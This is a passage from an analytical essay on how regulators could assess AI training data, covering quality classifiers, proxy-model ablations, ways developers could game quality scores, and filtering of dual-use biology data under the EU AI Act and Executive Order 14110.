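For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to rate the educational value of 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings and kept pages that it scored at least 3. The smaller model's F1 score, which combines the share of accepted pages that were good with the share of good pages that were accepted, was 82%. Llama 3's ratings determined which pages counted as good, so the F1 score doesn't measure whether a teacher would agree or whether the pages improved a model.

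Scoring all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 AI chips. At the same rate, a sample of 10 billion tokens would take about four hours. *MiniCPM4* (2025) notes that classifiers in the FineWeb-Edu style generally perform well but cost significantly more to run than those in the DataComp-LM style. An assessor working from samples can afford either.

The meaning of the scores is less clear. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier trained on good and ordinary examples estimates how much more common a kind of document is in the good set than on the web in general. If that ratio is r, a perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of good and ordinary examples would give the score r/(1 + r). A kind of document four times as common in the good set would score 0.8. One equally common in both would score 0.5, even if it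 were excellent.

The researchers, most of them at Apple, trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly selective subsets of a web crawl. Scores on a science test generally rose, but several models got worse at predicting the good examples. The classifier had favoured the part of the good examples least like the ordinary web, and that part happened to resemble the tests.

They also proposed a way to check whether a score reflects quality in general. Clean text should be easier to learn from, so a model trained on it should predict even dirty text better than a model trained on dirty text does. This held for mixtures with different shares of artificially damaged documents but not for subsets chosen by classifiers, and the researchers conclude that classifier scores capture something closer to style or subject.

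That fits what others report about DataComp-LM's classifier. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the classifier's good examples as mostly instructions and question-and-answer text. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that the classifier may have learned to mark news articles as low quality because they are not written as answers. The second paper promotes a rival method, which creates an incentive to look for such faults, but the mechanism is plausible.

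### Diversity and influence

A corpus of ten million excellent chemistry lessons would get a high average score from an educational classifier and produce a narrow model. Diversity measures try to catch this. One simple version sorts documents into topics and calculates

effective number of topics = e^(−Σ p ln p)

where p is each topic's share and Σ adds up the terms for all topics. Four topics with 25% each give exactly 4. If one topic has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the result is about 1.2. The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2022, applies the same idea to how similar documents are to one another, without a fixed list of topics.

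Most of the computation goes into comparing pairs of documents. A sample of 100,000 documents has about five billion pairs, though there are shortcuts. The result also depends on the topics or similarity measure the evaluator chose. High diversity is not good in itself, since random strings of letters are extremely diverse.

Influence estimates start from a finished model and ask which training items contributed to a particular output. The standard approximation is

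influence ≈ g_output · H⁻¹ · g_item

Here g_item is the direction in which a training item pushes the parameters, g_output is the direction that would make the output more likely, and H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the finished model. If the two directions agree after correcting for curvature, the item gets credit for the output.

H has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a large model. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation in 2023 to study models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that an item's influence dropped to almost nothing when they reversed the order of its key phrases, which suggests that the method is sensitive to wording as well as content. An assessor would also need the model's parameters and training data, and could assess only one output at a time. Influence could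 help explain a surprising ability, such as skill with laboratory protocols, but it is poorly suited to grading a dataset of 15 trillion tokens.

### Training small models on the data

A data ablation comes closest to measuring what the law is concerned with. The assessor trains otherwise identical models on different data and compares their test results. Doing this at full size would cost as much as developing the model again, so developers use small proxy models and assume that data that gives better results in them will also do so in large models.

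*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 1,050 models on 25 corpora, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points for each combination. For each of the 300 pairs of corpora, it checked whether the corpus that produced better small models also produced better billion-parameter models. Rankings from 150-million-parameter models were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and took about 2% of the compute used at a billion parameters.

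The method got roughly 60 of the 300 comparisons wrong, and it may do worse in regulatory use. Some of the pairs set an old, lightly filtered crawl against a modern one, which is probably an easy comparison. An assessor has to compare one competent developer's data with another's, which is likely to be harder.

Reliability also varied a lot by test. Results on simple science questions were predictable with tiny models, but results on yes-or-no questions about a passage were barely predictable. The small models solved almost no programming problems, so their scores there were useless for ranking data. Measuring the probability they gave to the correct answer fixed this and brought ranking accuracy to about 80%. This did not work for two mathematics tests, which is a serious gap because advanced reasoning is one of the abilities regulators most want to know about.

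Wang and colleagues found another weakness in proxy experiments. These experiments usually train every model with the same settings to be fair, but developers tune the settings to their data. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. In one comparison, DataComp-LM's data did better than a more strictly deduplicated version of itself at one learning rate, but worse at a slightly higher one.

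Their explanation starts from what a single step does to the loss on test text:

change in loss ≈ −η × a + (η²/2) × c

The value a measures how well the parameter changes produced by the training data match those that would reduce the loss on the test text, and c measures how much the step overshoots. Suppose corpus X has a = 10 and c = 40,000, while corpus Y has a = 8 and c = 10,000. At a learning rate of 0.00001, X looks better because it reduces the loss by about 0.000098, compared with about 0.00008 for Y. At 0.0003, a common choice for small models, Y looks better because it reduces the loss by 0.00195, compared with 0.0012 for X.

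Their remedy is to use a very small learning rate, where the first term dominates. They ranked 23 data sets with small models and then with larger ones whose settings they had tuned for each data set. At standard learning rates the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75, where 1 means identical order. At small learning rates it was above 0.92. The study rests on more than 20,000 training runs, though its largest models had about a billion parameters. But a proxy trained this way has hardly learned anything, and the researchers explain that its ranking mostly reflects how similar the training data is to the test text, so the choice of test text matters even more than usual.

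Rankings can also flip over a small range of model sizes. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compared different numbers of training passes over the same Wikipedia-derived data. Training for 36 passes gave better results than 24 at 35 million parameters, but clearly worse results at 80 million.

Ardalani and colleagues recommend fitting a scaling law to each data set instead of trusting a single small experiment, because the curves for different data sets can cross. However, Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting such curves, and none chose data better than ranking the data sets at one model size for the same compute. Fitted curves can in theory predict a crossing, which a single ranking can't, but they are apparently too uncertain to help much when the results from small models are noisy.

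### Two corpora that swap places

Suppose two developers each have a trillion tokens. Corpus A is 95% ordinary text and 5% code, and corpus B is 60% ordinary text and 40% code. For a test of general knowledge, an assessor counts a token of ordinary text as 1 and a token of code as 0.2. For a programming test, code counts as 1 and ordinary text as 0.1. (These weights are invented, but their direction is reasonable.)

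| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text (billion tokens) | 950 | 600 |
| Code (billion tokens) | 50 | 400 |
| Effective tokens for general knowledge (billion) | 960 | 680 |
| Effective tokens for code (billion) | 145 | 460 |

Corpus A is worth about 1.4 times as much as corpus B for general knowledge but less than a third as much for code. Corpus B has the higher average (570 to 552.5) if the two uses are weighted equally, but corpus A does (634 to 592) if general knowledge counts for 60%. Which corpus ranks higher in quality therefore depends on the weights the assessor chooses, and Annex XIII doesn't specify any.

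Real data sets behave similarly. Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, while those trained on plain FineWeb were better at predicting general web pages and Reddit posts. Ardalani and colleagues ranked 14 filtered data sets by the values in their fitted scaling laws, using many kinds of test text. Correlations between the rankings averaged only 0.3 to 0.5.

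The fixed weights in the example also ignore that a document's value depends on what else is in the mixture. A billion tokens of code add much more to a corpus that has none than to corpus B, and a second copy of Wikipedia adds very little to any corpus. Quality therefore can't be summed across corpora the way token counts can. The quality of two combined corpora could be higher than that of either one if each fills the other's gaps, or close to that of either one alone if they overlap.

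The effect of training data also depends on model size and training stage. When Mohri and colleagues added documents made of random strings to their training data, models with 15 million parameters got clearly worse, but the harm shrank as the models grew. The thousand worked solutions behind s1 were excellent data for fine-tuning a strong model, but would have had almost no effect if mixed into 15 trillion tokens of pre-training data.

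A quality score also reflects a particular idea of quality. Penedo and colleagues told Llama 3 to focus on knowledge suitable for grade school and middle school, because it otherwise favoured highly technical pages. That may well be a good choice for a general filter, but a regulator worried about advanced science would want nearly the opposite. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the same instructions for other languages, adding only the name of the language and its script. A page then earns points for fitting "school curricula", although it is unclear whose curricula this means.

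Scores also depend on the model that assigns them. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that different language models produced different distributions of scores for German web pages, and its researchers chose the model they thought gave the best results. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes several Arabic classifiers trained on different sets of examples. On one collection of web text, one classifier performed poorly and another moderately. A score of 3 may therefore represent a different standard in English than in Arabic.

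Researchers do not agree on what "data quality" covers. One measure in the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) combines how much padding, cutting and joining is needed to fit documents into training sequences. This affects how efficiently a model trains, but it is quite different from educational value or low perplexity.

Measuring compute is also ambiguous. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, acknowledge that there was no standard method, but argue that the details hardly matter when the compute for the largest runs grows about fourfold each year. The choice of method matters a great deal for quality, because two reasonable ways to measure it can disagree about which corpus is better.

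### When a score has legal consequences

Developers could optimise their data for any score that a regulator adopted. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, show how easily scores can be raised. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose from just under 1.2 to about 1.6. Depending on the classifier, 5% to just over 7% of the pages had scored 2 or less but passed the usual cut-off of 3 after rewriting. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas they checked.

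Students also rated 100 documents using the original instructions, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points below the language model's. The scores of these documents had changed unusually much, so the typical gap may be smaller, but the result suggests that some of the inflation comes from the model that supplied the ratings.

The experiment doesn't show that the higher scores were wrong. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train models on the rewritten pages, and developers rewrite web text because doing so can make it easier for models to learn from. But an assessor can't tell from the score whether the rewriting helped.

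Under the AI Act, a developer would usually want to lower its score, especially if it is close to being designated, because good data counts towards designation and designation brings extra duties. The easiest method is probably dilution. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens with an average score of 3.2 and adds 2 trillion tokens of junk that score 0. The average falls to about 2.7. Training on the junk would add 20% to the compute, but Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that a large model might lose little capability. The developer could also avoid most of the extra compute by keeping the junk in the collection but rarely sampling from it.

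Counting the tokens that score above a cut-off, instead of averaging scores, is a partial defence against dilution because adding junk doesn't change the count. Counts can also be added across corpora if no document is counted twice. But they are very sensitive to the cut-off. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens at a cut-off of 3 and 5.4 trillion at a cut-off of 2. A developer could also restyle good documents so that they score just below the cut-off.

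Ablations are harder to game than classifiers because they measure what a model learns from the data, but developers can still game them. A small proxy model trained on a fixed number of tokens from the diluted corpus would get fewer good documents, and junk also harms small models more. The assessor would therefore judge the corpus to be worse than it was for the developer's large model. If the developer ran the ablation itself, it could also choose a learning rate that made its data look ordinary. So the assessor would need to set the procedure, and preferably keep some of the tests secret.

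### Existing standards

ISO/IEC 25012, a well-known general data-quality standard from 2008, lists 15 characteristics of good data, including accuracy, completeness and consistency. The newer ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning. Its first four parts appeared in 2024 and a fifth, on governance, in 2025. The series adds characteristics such as balance, diversity, relevance and representativeness, but leaves each organisation to decide which characteristics matter for its purpose and what values are good enough.

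In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on the quality and governance of data sets to support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Those rules require data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began preparing material for a possible standard on documenting data sets and models. Good documentation would help an assessor but would not contain a capability score.

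These efforts would help a hospital check whether its records are fit for training a diagnostic tool, but they don't predict how capable a general model will become. An accurate and complete archive of spam could score well on several of the ISO characteristics and still be terrible training data. Forum arguments might teach a model quite a lot about reasoning even if they are full of factual errors.

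### What a usable standard would have to fix

A standard for capability would have to specify the reference model, including its size, design, number of training tokens and learning rate. Wang and colleagues' results suggest either a very small learning rate or separate tuning for every corpus. The standard would also need a fixed reference corpus, since "twice as good" requires a baseline, and the regulator would have to update that corpus as ordinary practice improved.

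The task set should produce separate results for knowledge, code, mathematics and any area of special concern. If the law requires a single number, the regulator has to publish the weights used to combine these results and defend them as a policy choice. The sampling rule should select documents in proportion to how often the model trained on them, so that a developer can't lower its score by adding junk it never used.

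People scoring data quality may be most tempted to leave out error bars. Magnusson and colleagues found that scores from repeated runs of the same billion-parameter model on the same corpus could have a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. If models trained on one corpus average 48% on a test and those trained on another average 46%, with three runs each and that standard deviation, the standard error of the difference is √(2²/3 + 2²/3), or about 1.6 points. The 2-point gap could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take eight runs per corpus.

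The assessor should also specify the comparison before running it. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) varied how a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data was arranged while keeping the amount fixed. The largest difference was −0.0619, but two repeats gave +0.0096 and −0.0146. The paper estimates that a difference between two single runs must exceed about 0.03 to stand out from noise if the researcher chose the comparison in advance, and about 0.14 if they picked it after searching through many. Only doubling the amount of new data for a skill had an effect clearly larger than the noise.

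The small scale of the test models is a bigger obstacle than the compute needed to train them. The whole DataDecide project used about 820,000 H100 hours, or roughly 780 hours per model on average, and most models with 150 million parameters or fewer should need much less than the largest ones. Its billion-parameter models each used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, around 1/14,000 of the AI Act's threshold. A standard could require results at three or more sizes, so that the assessor can at least see whether a corpus's advantage grows or shrinks as the model gets larger.

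## What the type of data shows about specific abilities

An assessor who can't give a corpus a single quality score may still be able to say what it contains, for instance that 3% of it is chemistry papers or that it has no viral genomes. This information could be more useful than an overall score to a regulator worried about one ability, provided that models tend to be good at the subjects in their training data and bad at the ones left out.

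*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) states that the type of data used to train a biological model is "intimately tied to the capabilities it ultimately possesses", and uses this claim as the basis for a proposal to control access to data.

### Necessary data and sufficient data

This claim implies that a type of data is both necessary and sufficient for an ability, so that a model has the ability if it was trained on the data and lacks it if it wasn't. A student who has read only novels will probably fail a chemistry exam, which suggests that reading some chemistry is necessary. But a student who has read the chemistry textbook can also fail, perhaps because they didn't know enough mathematics to follow it, so the textbook is not sufficient.

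An assessor who concludes that a model is weak at chemistry because its training data contains no chemistry is assuming that such data is necessary for the ability. To infer from a large amount of chemistry data that a model is good at chemistry, the assessor has to assume that the data is sufficient. Researchers test necessity by removing a type of data and sufficiency by adding it.

In practice both are matters of degree. For a test with a known score for guessing, one simple measure of necessity is

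share lost = (score with the data − score without it) / (score with the data − score for guessing)

Suppose a model scores 65% on four-choice chemistry questions, and an otherwise identical model trained without chemistry data scores 35%. Guessing gives 25%, so leaving out the data removed 30 of the model's 40 points above chance, or 75%.

### Removing a subject from a general language model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. They trained one model on ordinary data. For another, they deleted documents containing terms linked to dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful uses) and repeated a little of the remaining text to keep the number of tokens equal. They then tested both on WMDP-Bio,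 a public set of questions about knowledge related to biological threats. Its developers wrote the questions to be harmless in themselves.

Anthropic published a similar study the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) removed most documents about the programming language Rust, which made up about 0.2% of the corpus.

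| Experiment | Parameters | Data removed | Target ability, before and after | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 8.4% of documents in the main phase, 9.4% in the final phase | Multiple choice: 43.0% to 35.4%. Without seeing the choices: 36.3% to 24.4% | MMLU: 44.9% to 43.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Unpublished ("medium") | Unpublished | Multiple choice: 33.7% to 30.8% | No significant drop, though mathematics results were noisy |
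| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical words and phrases | Close to chance on two medical exams | Slight drop in biology |
| Marosi and Antal | 7 billion | 97% of Rust documents | Rust terms predicted correctly: 76% to 52% | Models compared at equal loss on other text |

In the first experiment, the filtered model lost 42% of the above-chance score when it could see all four possible answers, but lost all of it when it had to judge each answer separately. Multiple-choice questions often contain clues. Always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46% on the original WMDP-Bio questions. O'Brien and colleagues discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, but some clues probably remained, so the filtered model may have known less than its multiple-choice score suggests.

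In Anthropic's study the share lost was 33%. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so there was little knowledge to remove, and the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a strong model. In both studies the filtered models still scored above chance on the multiple-choice questions, so excluding data can leave some hazardous knowledge in place.

Filtering had little effect on other abilities. With a more careful filter in the final phase, O'Brien and colleagues kept the MMLU score almost unchanged, at 44.8%. However, the percentage of documents removed is a poor guide to how much relevant data there was. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. If a developer reports removing 8% of its data,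 an assessor should not conclude that 8% of the data was about the subject.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering hurt larger models more, relative to unfiltered models of the same size. They estimate that their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. That number is probably an extrapolation. If compute rose with the square of model size, as it does when developers increase training tokens in proportion to parameters, their largest ordinary model used only about 900 times as much compute as their smallest. The trend still suggests that more compute doesn't quickly make up for a subject missing from the training data.

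All this evidence comes from models far below the frontier, and much of it concerns harmless substitutes for the abilities that worry regulators. *DETER* (2026) also uses medicine and models of up to about a billion parameters, and it explicitly leaves open whether the trends it found extend to hazardous abilities or larger models.

The effect of filtering also depends on the kind of ability. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text, but the effects were much less durable, and some filtered models became easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get from only a small part of its data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. This hypothesis fits the results so far. An assessor should therefore treat missing data as evidence about what a model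 knows, not about how it behaves.

### What a model learns from everything else

The main argument against treating documents on a subject as necessary is that models generalise, so a model trained without them can still learn about the subject from related ones. A chess player whose king is under attack is "in check" and must respond to the threat. Marosi and Antal tested how far generalisation goes with models that predict moves in recorded chess games. They trained some models only on games in which no check occurred, then showed them positions with a check.

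Among legal replies to a check, models trained on games without checks ranked the human's move first in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games. So the models trained without checks had still learned almost everything they needed to choose a sensible reply.

The models trained without checks were less good at recognising which replies were legal. The researchers tested this with pairs of positions that offered the same two moves, where the legal move in one position was illegal in the other, so a model that ignored the position could never get both right. The smallest model trained without checks preferred the legal move in both positions for 65% of pairs and the largest for 78%, compared with 93% to 97% for models trained on ordinary games. The missing data mostly affected performance on one specific rule.

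Developers usually remove most of a subject instead of all of it, and Marosi and Antal offer a formula for that case. If f is the share of the relevant training examples that remain, then for models that are equally good at everything else

odds(f) = f × odds(all) + (1 − f) × odds(none)

The odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. Suppose a model trained on all the examples is right 90% of the time (odds of 9), and a model trained on none is right 50% of the time (odds of 1) because of what it learned from the rest of the data. If a filter leaves a tenth of the examples, the odds are 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, or about 64% correct. If the rest of the data taught much less, so that the model trained on none was right only 9% of the time (odds of about 0.1), the same filter would leave a model that is right about 50% of the time.

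The formula predicted results well for replies to check, and for recall of countries' capitals in a model with 7 billion parameters. For several other skills it was clearly inaccurate until the researchers fitted extra values, so it is more useful for thinking about filtering than for calculating a real model's abilities. It still shows that an assessor needs to know both how much data on the subject remained after filtering and how much the model could learn from its other data.

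Closely related data contributes most to a specific ability. In the chess experiments, removing training on other positions where a careless move would expose the king cut the contribution of the rest of the data by 63%, while removing randomly chosen positions cut it by 19% or 33%. If a developer excludes virology data but keeps molecular biology and medicine, the model probably retains much more ability in virology than if all three are excluded.

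The effect of neighbouring subjects may be smaller for facts than for rules. Shilov and colleagues trained two 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, one without biology and the other also without medicine, chemistry and earth science. They then fine-tuned both on biology until they matched an ordinary model. The first needed 85 million tokens and the second 92 million, so keeping the neighbouring subjects reduced the tokens needed by only about 8%.

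Models can also learn about a subject from stray text in documents about something else. A history article may contain two sentences about a disease, and a filter that judges whole documents will normally keep it. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some French from short quotations in English documents. In their own experiments, removing whole documents slowed the largest model's learning of medicine by a factor of about 30, far less than the factor of 7,000 they estimate for removing words and phrases. A developer's claim to have excluded a subject therefore means little without an estimate of how much text about it remained in the training data.

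### Protein and genome models

A model trained on proteins or DNA learns almost entirely from sequences, so if the developer leaves out one group of organisms, the model has little other data about that group. The databases also usually label each sequence with the organism it came from, which makes exclusion more reliable than it is for web pages, where developers have to guess each page's subject.

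The developers of ESM3, the protein-design models that Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to designate, left viral proteins out of some of their training data. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, this noticeably reduced the models' performance on tests related to viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. Evo 2 did poorly on tests involving viruses that infect humans, even though it had trained on about nine trillion base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) from across the rest of life.

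Poor results alone can't show that excluding the data caused them, because the tests might be hard for any model. But Black and colleagues reported in 2025 that later fine-tuning on the excluded type of data restored some of the performance, which supports the explanation that the model did poorly because it lacked that data. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe the recovered ability as modest and conclude that filtering is not enough by itself. For an assessor, the absence of a data type is evidence about the model as its developer released it, but other people can later change an openly released model.

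Biological models also generalise, within limits. Chan and colleagues report that ESM3 has designed a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. ESM3's training data included fluorescent proteins, so this is evidence that a model can design proteins very different from its examples, but not that it can do so without any examples of that kind.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. They assume that experimental measurements of what a virus does are especially important for the most worrying abilities, because sequences alone reveal too little. But they acknowledge that several models already make useful predictions from sequences alone, and that the levels would have to change if models can generalise well enough from large amounts of limited data. Their assumption seems reasonable for now,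 but it needs testing through more experiments that train models with and without particular data sets.

### Adding code and mathematics

Developers have long suspected that training on program code makes models better at general reasoning, because code is full of explicit steps that depend on one another. In 2024 Aryabumi and colleagues at the company Cohere tested this with models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Compared with training on text alone, adding code raised scores by up to 8.2% in relative terms on reasoning in ordinary language and by up to 4.2% on general knowledge. The gain on code itself was far larger, with performance rising by a factor of up to 12.

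Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen found more mixed results the same year. A higher share of code helped their models with mathematics and with tasks that require structured output, such as turning a sentence into a logical formula, but it could harm their performance on tasks that involve grammar or facts about the world. One reason is that when the total amount of data is fixed, each added token of code displaces a token of something else. The side effects of code therefore depend on how much a developer adds and what it replaces, so an assessor can't assume that a model trained on a lot of code reasons unusually well about law or biology.

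Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open models in 2025 and found that most of those with large gains in mathematics had improved little in other fields. They also trained one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, using two methods. Reinforcement learning produced gains that carried over to other subjects, while training on worked solutions often made the model worse at them. Both methods used the same type of data, so an assessor could not have predicted the result from a description of the data alone.

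The effect of added data also depends on what the model has already learned, as the LIMO fine-tuning experiment showed. Marosi and Antal found something similar when they withheld countries' capitals from a 7-billion-parameter model and then restored the same data at different points in its training. When they restored it at the last point, the model needed less than 2% of the tokens that a new model would need to learn the capitals. The model never reached the target level when they restored the data at any of three earlier points.

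The experiment also tested a scrambled list that paired each country with the wrong capital. For a model starting from scratch, the scrambled list was only slightly harder to learn than the true one, but the developed model needed 12 times as many tokens for the scrambled list as for the true one. Apparently the developed model had already inferred much about the real capitals from other text, and the restored data mostly completed that knowledge.

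The ability to write Rust also returned quickly. The model trained with 3% of the usual Rust documents wrote programs that compiled (meaning they were at least valid Rust) 18% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. After further training on an amount of ordinary data equal to 13% of its original training, it reached 37%, while the ordinary model was at 41%. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text did not bring their filtered model up to the unfiltered model's level. These results may not conflict, because 300 million tokens was equal to only 0.055% of that model's training data. They suggest that how well an exclusion holds depends on how much data and effort someone puts into reversing it.

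Specialised data can also let a small model beat a large one at a narrow task. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two models that outline objects in an image from a written description. The specialised one, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a standard test, while Google's general-purpose PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. The two models differ in design, so this is only weak evidence that the data made the difference. But it is a reason to look at specialised models that a compute threshold would miss.

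### Information supplied at the time of use

A model can also get information after training. A user can paste a document into the prompt, and many products let a model search the web or a company's files before it answers. Gupta and colleagues therefore define "data" as anything a model is exposed to in training or in use.

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and asked each one twice, with and without the summary. The models trained on filtered data did well when they were given the summary. Filtering had kept them from learning the facts in training, but they could still understand and use those facts when the text supplied them.

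The test was easy because the researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them with the summary. It shows that a filtered model can find an answer in a passage, but not that it could do expert work from many documents. The researchers also argue that a model with a search tool may add little, because people could run the same searches themselves. That seems right for looking up a single fact, but it is less convincing for a very capable model, which could find and combine many documents that a novice would struggle to understand.

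Excluding a subject from a general model's training data therefore limits what the model can recall about the subject more than its ability to work with it. Point (e) of Annex XIII covers access to tools, so an assessor can consider this, but only by looking at how people will use the model as well as at its training data. The problem is smaller for a protein or genome model, because a user can give it a sequence to start from, but it generally can't use a paper explaining what the sequence does.

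### What an assessor can conclude

The presence of a type of data is a good reason to test for the corresponding ability, but it is weak evidence that the ability exists. The evidence is weakest for subjects that appear in any large web crawl, because nearly every general model has trained on them. An unusual concentration, such as a large licensed collection of chemistry papers that competitors lack, is more informative. Small percentages can mislead, because a subject that makes up 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token corpus still has 30 billion tokens. A 0.2% share was enough for Marosi and Antal's ordinary model to write valid Rust almost half the time.

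The absence of data supports a somewhat stronger conclusion, at least about detailed factual knowledge. If a developer removed nearly all the text on a specialised subject, the model will probably know much less about it than its general ability would suggest. The assessor should then ask how much text got past the filter, which related subjects remained and whether the model can search. Verifying the removal is a separate problem. Assessors should also give more weight to removal before training than to a later attempt to make a model forget. In the chess experiments, models that had never trained on the withheld skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had learned it and then had it removed.

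Both conclusions are firmer for narrow scientific models, because those models have fewer other ways to learn about a missing subject and are less able to draw on documents when in use. If a genome model has not been trained on a certain kind of virus, an assessor can reasonably expect it to predict the properties of those viruses poorly without further training. The same claim about a general language model would need support from a capability evaluation. This is awkward for the AI Act, because the Commission's current guidelines point towards excluding models like ESM3, for which the type of training data is most informative.

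## Writing a rule that turns on the type of data

The case for judging a model by the type of its training data is strongest for biological models, and the best-known rule of that kind applied to them. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the US government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

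Both thresholds applied until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions (Federal Register, 2023). A company above either one had to report its current and planned training, its security measures, who held the model's parameters, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Crossing a threshold did not stop a company from training or releasing a model.

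### Why the biological threshold was lower

The order did not explain the lower figure, but the likely reason is that a specialised model can be very good at its task with little compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shape of a protein, which took minimal compute compared with a frontier language model. The article also counts more than 200 models of all kinds above 10^23 operations. Applying a threshold that low to every model would have produced many reports about harmless ones, so it made sense to limit it to one type of data.

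At first the rule covered almost no models. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* surveyed nearly a hundred biological models, with data up to January 2024, and found one above the threshold. That model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion protein tokens, for a total of 6 × 10^11 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^23 operations. Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap developed it, so a US reporting duty probably wouldn't have applied to it.

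More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold, and the compute used for biological models was growing 8 to 10 times a year. American models soon passed the threshold. The largest version of ESM3 has 98 billion parameters and trained on 771 billion tokens, which implies at least 4.5 × 10^23 operations. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on about nine trillion base pairs, which implies roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations. Evo 2 came out in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked.

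The case for choosing 10^23 in particular was weak. Researchers have measured scaling laws for language models over many orders of magnitude, but they knew much less about how biological models improve with compute. Epoch AI reports that protein models have gained a lot from scale and xTrimoPGLM-100B beat a model with 15 billion parameters on most standard tests. But a model can get better at predicting protein structure without getting better at predicting how easily a virus spreads, which depends on the host as well as the virus. The threshold was therefore a reasonable guess about where to start looking, rather than a measured point at which models become dangerous.

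President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a reporting rule under it in September 2024. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes that rule's future as uncertain because Executive Order 14179 required a review of everything agencies had done under the revoked order. Later policy has put more weight on using scientific data than on restricting it. Executive Order 14363 of November 2025 treats the government's scientific data and computing as strategic national assets for AI, according to *Executive Order 14363 Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. Neither Order 14179 nor Order 14363 set a new threshold for biological models.

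### What "primarily" measures

The 2023 order did not define "primarily", and whether a model's training data is primarily of one type can depend entirely on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a developer trains a model on one trillion tokens of protein sequences and one trillion tokens of English text. Each sequence token is one letter, or one byte, while each text token averages four letters, or four bytes. The model goes through the sequences twice and the text once.

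| Unit | Sequences (trillion) | Text (trillion) | Share of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the data set | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Bytes in the data set | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Tokens seen in training | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Bytes seen in training | 2 | 4 | 33% |

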